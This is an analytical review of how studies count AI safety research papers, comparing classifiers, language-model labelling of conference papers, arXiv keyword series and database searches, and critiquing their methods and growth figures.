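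India's 1,481% growth started from a very small number of articles. If growth was steady, India went from about 65 safety articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, and the United States went from about 1,500 to 2,500, so both countries added roughly the same number. Indian articles averaged 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones, although newer articles have had less time to be cited.

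Changes in affiliation data also make it hard to compare institutional rankings between editions. In the 2018–2023 edition, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles. In the 2019–2024 edition, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, and Google has dropped to seventh with 363. Google may not have published less, because ETO doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent, so articles from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" can count separately. No institution dominates the field, since even Carnegie Mellon contributed to only about 1% of the articles.

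### Finding the papers of 2024

ETO had built its safety classifier by May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Its rules and training articles therefore predate most research on chatbots. ETO's change log records new data sources and new methods for identifying research fields since then, but no retraining of the safety classifier.

Much of the older vocabulary is still in use, so an article on the robustness or bias of a language model could match rules written for earlier systems. The final model can also learn from words outside the rules if they were common enough in the training articles. But an article on "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) might contain few of the terms that marked safety research in 2022. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warned in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches "run the risk of going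 stale". For newer subjects, they gave a language model written instructions instead of rules. This approach identified research on developing language models with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0 on their test sample.

Some of the country figures are consistent with a classifier that misses newer work. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, American safety articles increased by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while those on language models increased by 288%. American output in adversarial machine learning, an older subject closely connected with robustness, fell by 9% over the same period, according to the Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning*. If the classifier mostly recognises older subjects, its American count would be expected to grow slowly.

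The comparison has limits, because ETO identifies adversarial machine learning by a different method. It finds 8,984 Chinese articles on that subject, more than the 6,772 it counts for the whole of AI safety. Part of the reason is that the Almanac assigns each article to three subjects, which ETO notes tends to increase the totals. Missing affiliations could also have lowered the American safety count. The big jump in 2023 suggests that the classifier was still picking up at least some of the new research that year.

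If the rules have gone out of date, the Almanac most likely underestimates growth after 2022. However, ETO also used publication year as a clue when writing its rules, because it thought the year would help separate safety articles from unrelated ones. If a rule makes recent articles more likely to count as safety, it would add some growth to the results, whatever the articles were about. ETO hasn't published the individual rules or said how much weight the year carries in the final model. Labelling a random sample of AI articles from each year by hand would show whether precision and recall have changed, but the published error rates all come from the original test set.

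## Conference papers sorted by language models

A language model can sort papers using a written definition of AI safety, without first being trained on thousands of labelled examples. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used this method, three on conference papers and one on papers from leading companies and universities. Conferences suit the method because each publishes a list of every paper it accepted, which gives an exact total for calculating the share about AI safety.

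The conferences' own subject labels are too coarse to identify safety papers. At ICLR in 2024, one label covered fairness, safety and privacy. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 535 papers under that label, with no way to tell which were about safety.

### Two growth curves that nearly match

An online tracker launched in 2026 covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify each of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 as safety, ethics, reliability or general capabilities, based on its title and abstract. The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper. The makers published their prompt and the model's reason for every decision, but their write-up gives no error rates.

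Silva and Oduro covered the same three conferences and seven others: AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They used two versions of a newer DeepSeek model. The first screened all 69,290 papers and kept any that might be about ethics or safety, including 3,172 possible safety papers. The second classified safety in each of these as a side note, one of several equal aims or the main aim, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with definitions and worked examples of difficult cases. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers.

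| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share of accepted papers | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers rose 3.7-fold in the tracker and 3.6-fold in Silva and Oduro's count. The conferences in both counts accepted about 35% more papers overall, so safety's share rose about 2.7-fold. Since then, the tracker's share has grown more slowly in relative terms, about 1.5-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026, but it has risen by a similar number of percentage points each year (2.6 in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026). The two conferences counted so far for 2026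 already have more safety papers than all three had in 2025.

The timing of the jump fits the publication lag after ChatGPT's release, but one of Silva and Oduro's rules may also have made it steeper. They count papers on attacking image classifiers as reliability research and papers on attacking language models as safety research. A group that switched from image models to chatbots in 2023 would have started adding to the safety count while doing much the same kind of work.

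The close match between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks. The three conferences they share supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers. Both studies have the same number of accepted papers from those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and their totals for 2024 differ by one. The four classes have almost the same names in both studies, and Silva and Oduro's list of 19 safety subjects includes all 17 of the tracker's. Both studies also use models from the DeepSeek family, so if those models too readily classify abstracts about chatbots as safety research, both counts contain the same error.

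### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family, using the same prompts.

| Decision | Agreement between models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as ethics or safety, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Choose one of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Judge whether ethics or safety is more than a side note | 85% | 0.46 |
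| Choose a group of subjects | 85% | 0.83 |
| Judge whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Judge whether the paper focuses on race | 98% | 0.75 |
| Judge whether the abstract names Black communities | about 100% | 0.91 |

The label with the lowest kappa decides which papers enter the final count. Its kappa is low partly because 77% of the screened papers pass the test. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, is 0.79. One author read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this label and sided with the study's model on 29. At the screening stage, the same author sided with Gemma on 18 of 30 disagreements. All 18 were papers that the study's model should have dropped, though the second stage could still remove them. Nobody checked the papers on which the two models agreed, so any mistakes the models share remain in the count.

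Silva and Oduro argue that the screening didn't create the trend, because the final share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year. This is good evidence that safety's share rose by about six points, but much weaker evidence for the 13-fold increase, because a fixed gap matters far more when the share is small. Adding the gap back gives a screened share of 2.0–2.5% in 2020 and 7.9–8.4% in 2025, only a three- to fourfold increase.

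By the same arithmetic, the second stage rejected at least three-quarters of the possible safety papers from 2020 but no more than a quarter of those from 2025. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that authors became more committed to safety as the field grew. The model may also have recognised safety aims more easily in recent abstracts because they use the vocabulary of its prompt. The starting count of 34 papers depends heavily on the model's decisions. If it had wrongly rejected ten papers from 2020, the true growth would be 29-fold rather than 38-fold.

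Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Ethics had stayed at roughly 5–7% of accepted papers throughout, so it grew about as fast as the conferences. The overall lead is too small to mean much, since reclassifying 35 safety papers as ethics would reverse it. The lead is more secure at the seven machine learning and language processing conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 on ethics.

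### What the safety papers study

| Subject | What it covers | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works inside | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as people intend | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding attacks | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
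| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | Limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
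| Biological risk | Misuse of AI to cause disease | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together make up 1.3%, or 28 papers in six years. The tracker's figures for the same two groups are 60% and 4.3%.

Some of the difference arises because the models sorted papers on neighbouring subjects differently. The tracker has more papers on adversarial robustness and fewer on red-teaming, but the two subjects together make up 25% of the safety papers in each study. The tracker also has five times as many papers on dangerous-capability tests. Silva and Oduro had a separate subject for tests of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, some of which the tracker's model might have classified as dangerous-capability tests. The tracker's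 total also includes papers from 2026, which make up 43% of its safety papers.

In Silva and Oduro's count, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were on understanding how models work. By 2025 that share had fallen to a third, while the share on attacking, testing or constraining models had risen from 18% to 60%. The number of papers on understanding models still grew, from about 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 18% of safety papers to 0.6%, although the number of papers rose from about six to about eight.

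The studies disagree about the early years. The tracker's makers found that adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, but Silva and Oduro's 2020 figures allow for only about six papers on robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and tests combined. The models must therefore have chosen partly different papers, so the similar totals for those years are partly a coincidence.

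Silva and Oduro collected these figures to examine which harms the field takes seriously. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, most work on social bias counts as ethics, so some of this contrast is inevitable. They therefore also looked at the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

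They also point out that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field hardly appear in its conference papers. But the 1.3% figure for research on those risks is probably too low. Each paper is counted under only one main subject, so a paper that attacks a chatbot to extract instructions for making a weapon could count as red-teaming. The count also leaves out company reports, where much of the testing for dangerous capabilities appears.

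### A broader count of safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, including many workshop papers and demonstrations, and kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then screened these in batches of eight and kept 6,442 whose main contribution was to safety or ethics.

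Roytburg and Miller's prompt defines safety broadly, as making advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. They tell the model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field, along with datasets and surveys that add nothing new on safety or ethics. Only about a quarter of the papers they class as safety also appear in Silva and Oduro's narrower count of safety papers.

The keyword search needed the second step. In a test on 225 papers, the search alone caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. The 91% is probably too high for papers in general, because Roytburg and Miller took the test papers from the same surveys they had used to choose the keywords. Those papers were therefore especially likely to contain the keywords.

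Two people then checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111. One agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so the figure appears to be the agreement rate uncorrected for chance. If each person accepted papers at Gemini's overall rate of 54%, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

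Gemini kept 98% of the ICLR papers that had passed the keyword search, but only 53% of the NeurIPS papers that had. The keyword search had passed more than twice as large a share of NeurIPS papers as of ICLR papers. The two conferences publish similar research, so these differences probably come from how the team processed the records.

Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to divide the final set. They found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. The paper charts the two fields' growth from year to year but doesn't give the yearly counts. The last year, 2025, is also badly incomplete because the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings weren't yet available. Those two conferences supply 43% of Silva and Oduro's papers for that year. The study is therefore better evidence of how large the two fields are than of how fast either is growing.

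Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, linked those who had written together, and labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. This method guarantees part of the result. An author counts as purely safety only if all of their papers count as safety, and the same goes for ethics. Co-authors share at least one paper, so a purely safety author can never be linked to a purely ethics author. If two such people write together, at least one of them becomes a "mixed" author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

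Roytburg and Miller compared the network with copies whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found more separation than chance would produce. But shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and their shared papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the separation comes from the labelling. The two communities may well be far apart, but this network is weaker evidence of that than the 83.1% figure suggests.

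### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) selected papers by institution rather than by conference. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author from one of five companies or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, and the team added others from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

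Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for 23 words, including common ones such as "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the set. An OpenAI model then cut it to 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability". Their definition of that category covers the whole life of an AI product and includes bias, privacy and tests of how well models perform. They report no test of how accurately the OpenAI model sorted the papers.

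The table by Strauss and colleagues lists 795 safety papers and 6,104 "all generative AI" papers for the universities, and 383 and 2,157 for the companies. The four numbers add up to 9,439, so the "all" row must leave out the safety papers despite its label. Safety papers therefore made up 11.5% of the universities' papers (795 of 6,899) and 15.1% of the companies' (383 of 2,540). Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. On that basis, the universities produced 438 safety papers, or 12% of their total, and the companies produced 255, or 17%.

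These shares are higher than the 6% that Silva and Oduro found for 2025, mainly because the definition is broader and the corpus includes only generative AI papers. The higher shares don't show that leading universities pay more attention to safety than others do.

The study provides little evidence about growth. It compares 2020–2022 with 2023 to March 2025 and finds a marked increase in papers on alignment and testing, but it gives no yearly counts of safety papers. The database also has gaps. One of the most influential alignment papers of 2022, in which OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions, appears only in an earlier version with no citations.

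Total output on generative AI appears to fall between 2023 and 2024, at several universities as well as at companies. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, but that wouldn't explain a fall at universities. Missing records are a likelier cause there, since the leading conferences accepted about 35% more papers that year.

### Research outside the main conferences

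Besides workshops, preprints and company reports, Silva and Oduro left out journals and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The tracker's conference totals match theirs in most years, so it probably leaves out those tracks too. The omission matters for dangerous-capability research because benchmark tracks are meant for papers such as those presenting new questions to test whether a model could help make a pathogen.

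New subjects often appear first in the workshops held alongside the main conferences. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced prizes worth $100,000, half of them for papers that explained their connection to existential risk. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise such risks. That year, the tracker found only 48 safety papers in the main programmes of the three conferences it covers. If researchers later moved similar work from workshops to the main programmes, the move would appear as growth in the tracker's counts.

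In natural language processing, leaving workshops out of paper counts may not distort the mix of subjects much. *From Interpretability to Control* compared a workshop on trustworthy language technology with 2,169 papers from four main conferences. It found the conference papers by searching titles for 30 keywords, then sorted them with a language model. The workshop's subjects closely followed those of the conferences. But the comparison covers only one workshop, and it can't show how many safety papers the main-conference counts miss.

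The conference counts also leave out the large computer security conferences, such as USENIX Security, where researchers publish some of their work on attacking and defending language models. Roytburg and Miller did include one specialist conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and 112 of its 130 papers passed both of their filters. They excluded preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many later appear at a conference, so including them would count the same work twice.

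Forum posts are harder still to count. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database that started with papers, and its maker was still working on a way to add posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and personal blogs. In *You Should Go to ML Conferences*, one attendee guessed that conferences have two or three times as much relevant work on the safety of current kinds of AI as a reader would find by following LessWrong. Forums probably have more of the theoretical work, which Kirchner and colleagues found mostly on the Alignment Forum. Silva and Oduro found only 37 papers on agent foundations in six years of conferences.

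## Keyword counts on arXiv and in other databases

A researcher can count safety papers with a keyword search, without a trained classifier or language model. The researcher lists phrases that safety papers use, joins them with "or", and chooses where to search, usually the titles and abstracts in a few arXiv categories. arXiv's search service then returns the number of papers submitted in a given year that contain at least one of the phrases. Repeating the search for each year produces a series, which anyone else can check by running the same searches.

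A genealogy of AI safety research compiled in 2026 includes 23 series of keyword counts, one for each line of research, alongside its record of grants and new organisations. The compiler searched for several synonyms for each subject and chose categories relevant to that subject. The search for adversarial robustness, for example, also covers computer vision and security.

Adding up the 23 series would count some papers more than once, because they match several searches. For example, a paper on interpreting a chatbot trained on people's ratings could count under both interpretability and human feedback. The compiler therefore also ran one combined search for safety phrases, which counts each paper once. The series from that search is the right one for measuring the field as a whole.

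### Three problems with words

Like "alignment", the words "safety" and "robust" are also used outside AI safety research. "Safety" appears in abstracts about drugs and road traffic, and engineers in many fields call their methods "robust". Longer phrases help, but the genealogy's compiler found that even "AI control" and "value learning" brought in unrelated papers. The search for truthfulness found mostly ordinary language research on factual errors, so the compiler left it out of the field's total. Roytburg and Miller's keyword filter also produced false matches, which they removed using a language model.

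Keyword counts can exaggerate growth when a term is new. Hardly any AI papers mentioned "jailbreaks" before people began jailbreaking chatbots, and "red-teaming" was mainly a military and computer security term. Counts for both terms start near zero, so almost any later number looks like enormous growth. "Agent foundations" barely appears on arXiv before 2024, although researchers had been working on the subject for about a decade.

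The third problem is that researchers change the terms they use for the same kind of work. A researcher who wrote about "adversarial examples" in 2019 might describe a similar attack on a chatbot as a "jailbreak" in 2024. A search for "jailbreak" counts the later paper as growth, while a search for "adversarial examples" shows a decline. The word "safety" could also fall out of use. In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name too. If researchers also stop using the word, a search for "AI safety" will miss work that it would once have found.

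### Human feedback and interpretability

| Year | Human feedback | Interpretability, narrow search | Combined safety search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |
| Growth, 2021–2025 | 71-fold | 9.5-fold | 10.9-fold |

The fastest growth is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The genealogy's search terms were "RLHF", reward models, preference optimisation and "DPO". DPO (direct preference optimisation), a simpler method that doesn't use the second model, first appeared in 2023, so that term could add almost nothing to the earlier counts.

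Research on learning from people is much older than the terms now used for it. Toner and Acharya identified three reward learning clusters, which contained nearly 2,900 relevant papers before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison is loose because those clusters span many years and databases, and many of the papers are about robots. Still, a search that finds only 25 papers for 2021 must miss much of the work that led to RLHF. The 71-fold increase therefore exaggerates the growth of this research, though it may be a fair measure of how quickly the newer methods spread.

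The genealogy's compiler interprets the series as a safety topic becoming ordinary practice. RLHF and DPO became standard ways to train commercial chatbots, and most people stopped thinking of them as safety research. The numbers are consistent with this account but can't confirm it, because the search counts both papers that use DPO to improve a model's mathematics and papers that test whether human feedback teaches a model to flatter. Determining how the proportions changed would require reading a sample of papers from each year. The topic list by Xue and colleagues gives the account some support because it groups preference alignment with the language model topics.

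The search terms for the interpretability series originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which brought in papers from all over machine learning. Dropping it cut the count severalfold. The narrower search covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model, and two of its tools, probing and sparse autoencoders. Probing involves training a small classifier on a model's internal numbers to see what information they contain. Sparse autoencoders break those numbers down into parts that people may be able to recognise.

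Removing the bare word probably improved precision throughout, but it made the search depend more on recent vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to study language models only in 2023, so some of the later growth comes from one new tool. The narrower search would also miss older papers that explained a network's behaviour in different words. The change may therefore have lowered recall more in the early years than in the later ones, which would make growth look faster.

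The compiler rates the noise in each series as low, medium or high by judgement, not from a measured error rate. Early searches used single phrases, and later ones added synonyms. The compiler warned that much of the apparent jump in individual series came from these wider searches, and eventually rebuilt all 23 series by one method. Each final series uses the same terms for every year, so wider searches can't explain the growth within it, but the terms may suit recent papers better than older ones.

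The combined series more than doubled in 2023 and grew by another 146% in 2024. arXiv papers appear within days of submission, so publication lag should affect them much less than conference papers. Both arXiv and conference counts rose most sharply in 2024. If lag alone explained the conference jump, arXiv's sharpest rise should have come earlier, so part of that jump probably reflects research that began well after ChatGPT's release.

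### "Responsible AI" at six conferences

The AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a keyword count of papers on "responsible AI" at AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and two conferences on AI's social effects, AIES and FAccT. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found 992 papers in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 1,521 in 2025, a further rise of 19%.

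The keywords cover four subjects, and a paper can count under more than one.

| Subject | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 162 | 285 | 521 | 641 | 4.0-fold |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 169 | 408 | 462 | 8.1-fold |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 231 | 355 | 405 | 4.6-fold |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 92 | 186 | 248 | 6.4-fold |
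| All papers, each counted once | 329 | 696 | 1,278 | 1,521 | 4.6-fold |

Well over half of the subject labels in 2025 are for fairness, transparency or privacy, so the overall total is a poor measure of research on safety in the narrow sense. Alignment has no heading of its own. Even "safety" has a broad meaning in the report, which gives the example of an industrial control system that switches to manual control when it detects something unusual.

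The report calls security and safety the "largest and fastest growing area". Security and safety added the most papers in 2025 (120 more than in 2024, a 23% rise), but privacy grew by a larger percentage (33%). Over the whole period, security and safety had the smallest percentage growth of the four areas because it started with the most papers. The online tracker's safety count rose 83-fold over the same years, from only 9 papers. The starting count in the AI Index was much higher. The index covers more conferences and probably also includes older security research that the tracker classified as reliability.

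The number of security and safety papers fell slightly from 285 in 2022 to 276 in 2023, then nearly doubled in 2024. Counts made by language models rose most sharply in the same year, so two quite different methods give the same timing for the growth, though not the same scale.

Responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general AI conferences in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, which would mean that the growth in responsible AI papers mostly followed the growth of the conferences. But the shares at individual conferences vary widely from year to year. Between 2023 and 2024, ICML's share rose from 3.4% to 8.2%, while NeurIPS's share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% and its number of transparency papers fell from 183 to 83. Researchers seldom change subject that quickly, so differences in the conference records or in how the search was run are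 a more likely cause. The long-run trend is therefore more reliable than any single year's change.

The country figures call for even more caution. The newer edition raises the American count for 2024 from 669 to 788, although the total for that year is unchanged. It then shows American papers halving to 394 in 2025 while Chinese papers rise from 322 to 812. China's output may well have overtaken America's, but such a large swing in one year suggests that the report also changed how it assigned papers to countries.

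### Two phrases in Scopus

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a much simpler search. They searched Scopus, a large commercial database of scholarly publications, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 documents dated up to 20 June 2025.

The study's main finding is that 81.58% of the documents come from the last five years (2021 to mid-2025). Any literature that grows quickly and steadily is mostly recent, so this percentage can't show that anything changed after 2022. If the number of papers had risen by 40% every year for decades, about 81% would still be from the latest five years.

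The yearly counts rose from 31 in 2019 to 47 in 2021, fell to 45 in 2022, then rose to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. The count for the first half of 2025 was 120. Azmi and colleagues date the rapid growth from 2020, but the clearest acceleration in their table comes after 2022.

| Keyword count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" or "safe AI", Scopus | 45 | 86 | 198 | 4.4-fold |
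| Combined safety search, arXiv | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 5.1-fold |
| Responsible AI, six conferences | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1.8-fold |

The Scopus and arXiv counts grew similarly, although the arXiv count was about eleven times as large in 2024. The responsible AI count grew much more slowly, in part because it includes older subjects whose terms were already established.

The Scopus search uses only two phrases, so it finds people who call their work "AI safety", whatever they study. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie as the most productive institutions, with 25 documents each. The most prolific author, Roman Yampolskiy, also has 25. He works at Louisville and has written about AI safety under that name for many years.

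Azmi and colleagues say they intended to include only original research, but the set also contains three editorials, an erratum and 15 "conference reviews", which describe whole volumes of proceedings. They also say they selected the 608 most cited publications. If the search returned more than 608, this would have removed mainly recent papers, which have had little time to collect citations, and the true growth would be faster than the table shows.

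### Dividing by arXiv's own growth

arXiv has grown quickly too, and AI accounts for much of the increase. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent carry out most of the analysis under his direction, estimated growth rates for January 2022 to November 2025. Papers outside computer science increased by about 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run average. Computer science papers increased by 24% a year, and those in cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, by 47%. A safety series could therefore rise steeply just by keeping up with its surroundings.

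Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected cs.AI papers for a study of collaboration between universities and companies. The genealogy's combined safety search found 351 papers for 2021, equal to 2.8% of their cs.AI total for that year (12,520), and 3,813 for 2025, equal to 8.5% of the total (44,832).

| Year | Combined safety search | cs.AI papers | Safety papers per 100 cs.AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
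| 2021 | 351 | 12,520 | 2.8 |
| 2022 | 427 | 14,805 | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 890 | 21,847 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 33,061 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 44,832 | 8.5 |

The number of safety papers rose 10.9-fold, but cs.AI grew 3.6-fold over the same years, so the ratio of safety papers to cs.AI papers only tripled. If safety papers had grown at the same rate as cs.AI, there would have been about 1,260 of them in 2025, roughly 2,550 fewer than the actual count. Dividing by cs.AI's growth also reduces the increase in the narrow interpretability series from 9.5-fold to 2.7-fold, and that in RLHF from 71-fold to 20-fold.

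The result is a ratio, not a true share, because the genealogy's searches reach into other categories and some of the safety papers may not be in cs.AI. Dividing by the category total also doesn't correct for safety papers that the search terms miss. If a search misses half of them in 2021 and a tenth in 2025, the ratio will overstate growth, just as the count does.

The combined safety series grew 8.9-fold between 2022 and 2025. How this compares with growth on arXiv also depends on the category chosen. The growth figures below for computer science and machine learning come from applying Contaldi's yearly rates over three years.

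| Compared with | Growth of that category, 2022–2025 | Growth of the safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 3.0-fold | 2.9-fold |
| All computer science | 1.9-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 1.6-fold | 5.5-fold |

cs.AI gives the most cautious answer, but its growth may be partly a change of label. Authors can list a paper in several categories, and both studies count a cs.AI paper even if its main category is something else. If authors of language model papers began adding cs.AI more often, the category would grow faster than AI research did.

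According to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, arXiv's own figures show that submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but Contaldi's figures for January to September imply that they only doubled. The difference may arise because arXiv counted papers by their main category alone. In that case, many authors must have made cs.AI their main category when they would once have chosen another. Dividing counts of safety papers by a total that rose sixfold could make a growing share look like a shrinking one.

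### New rules at arXiv

Keyword counts are also comparable across years only if arXiv accepts the same kinds of papers each year. In late October 2025, it began requiring survey and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder reported that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion.

Survey papers have a large effect on keyword counts because they mention so many subjects. One survey of chatbot risks could match searches for jailbreaks, red-teaming, alignment and interpretability without reporting any new experiment. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) counted 10,063 surveys in arXiv's computer science categories between 2020 and 2024, with a spike after 2022, and attributed much of the spike to AI writing tools. Surveys probably inflated safety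 counts during those years. arXiv's new rule on surveys will tend to lower later counts, even if researchers do just as much original work.

A year later, arXiv announced a broader restriction in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers per calendar month in any field, with no more than three under consideration at once. Rejected papers still count towards the monthly limit.

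The latest surge came mainly from outside AI. Contaldi found that mathematics submissions more than doubled in the year to September 2026, after companies released AI agents that could work on long tasks by themselves. Submissions to cs.AI stayed close to their already steep trend. The cs.AI total therefore shows no sign of a sudden increase in machine-written papers before the limit began, though the limit also applies to AI researchers.

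The monthly submission limit could distort counts of safety papers. A researcher with four papers ready in October might hold two back until November, post them on another site, or combine them into fewer, longer papers. Each choice changes the monthly count without changing the amount of research. Combining papers or posting them elsewhere would also lower the yearly count. Safety's share of all papers would be distorted less, provided safety researchers are no more likely than others to reach the limit.

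The effect may be small, because the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month, which Contaldi used as an estimate of the largest share the limit could affect. This figure may not apply to AI, where teams are usually larger. A larger team is more likely to include a prolific author, but it also has more people who can submit.

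arXiv received another record number of submissions in October, 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions therefore kept growing under the limit, although the total might have been higher without it. The 2026 count will combine nine months under the old rule with three under the new one, so 2027 will be the first full year under the limit if arXiv keeps it. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, so the rules may change again before then.

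## How the definition of safety changes the count

Researchers who counted AI safety papers got different totals partly because they searched different collections. They also disagreed about which subjects belong to AI safety. Five sources describe enough of their rules to compare: ETO, Silva and Oduro, Roytburg and Miller, Stanford HAI's AI Index, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which describes the 2026 conference tracker.

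### Five sets of rules

| Subject | ETO | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Tracker | AI Index, "security and safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | In for unwanted bias; out for arguments about what fairness means | Ethics, unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models | Ethics | Ethics | Out (own heading) |
| Privacy | Mostly out | Ethics for private training methods; safety for extracting data from language models | Ethics | No rule in the write-up | Out (own heading) |
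| Robustness | In | Safety for language models and agents; reliability for narrow image models | Safety | Safety for resisting attacks; other reliability work has its own class | In for attacks; no keyword for robustness |
| Explainability | In | Reliability, or ethics if written for the people affected | Safety | Reliability | Out (under transparency) |
| Interpretability | Not named, but explainability is in | Safety | Safety | Safety | Out (under transparency) |

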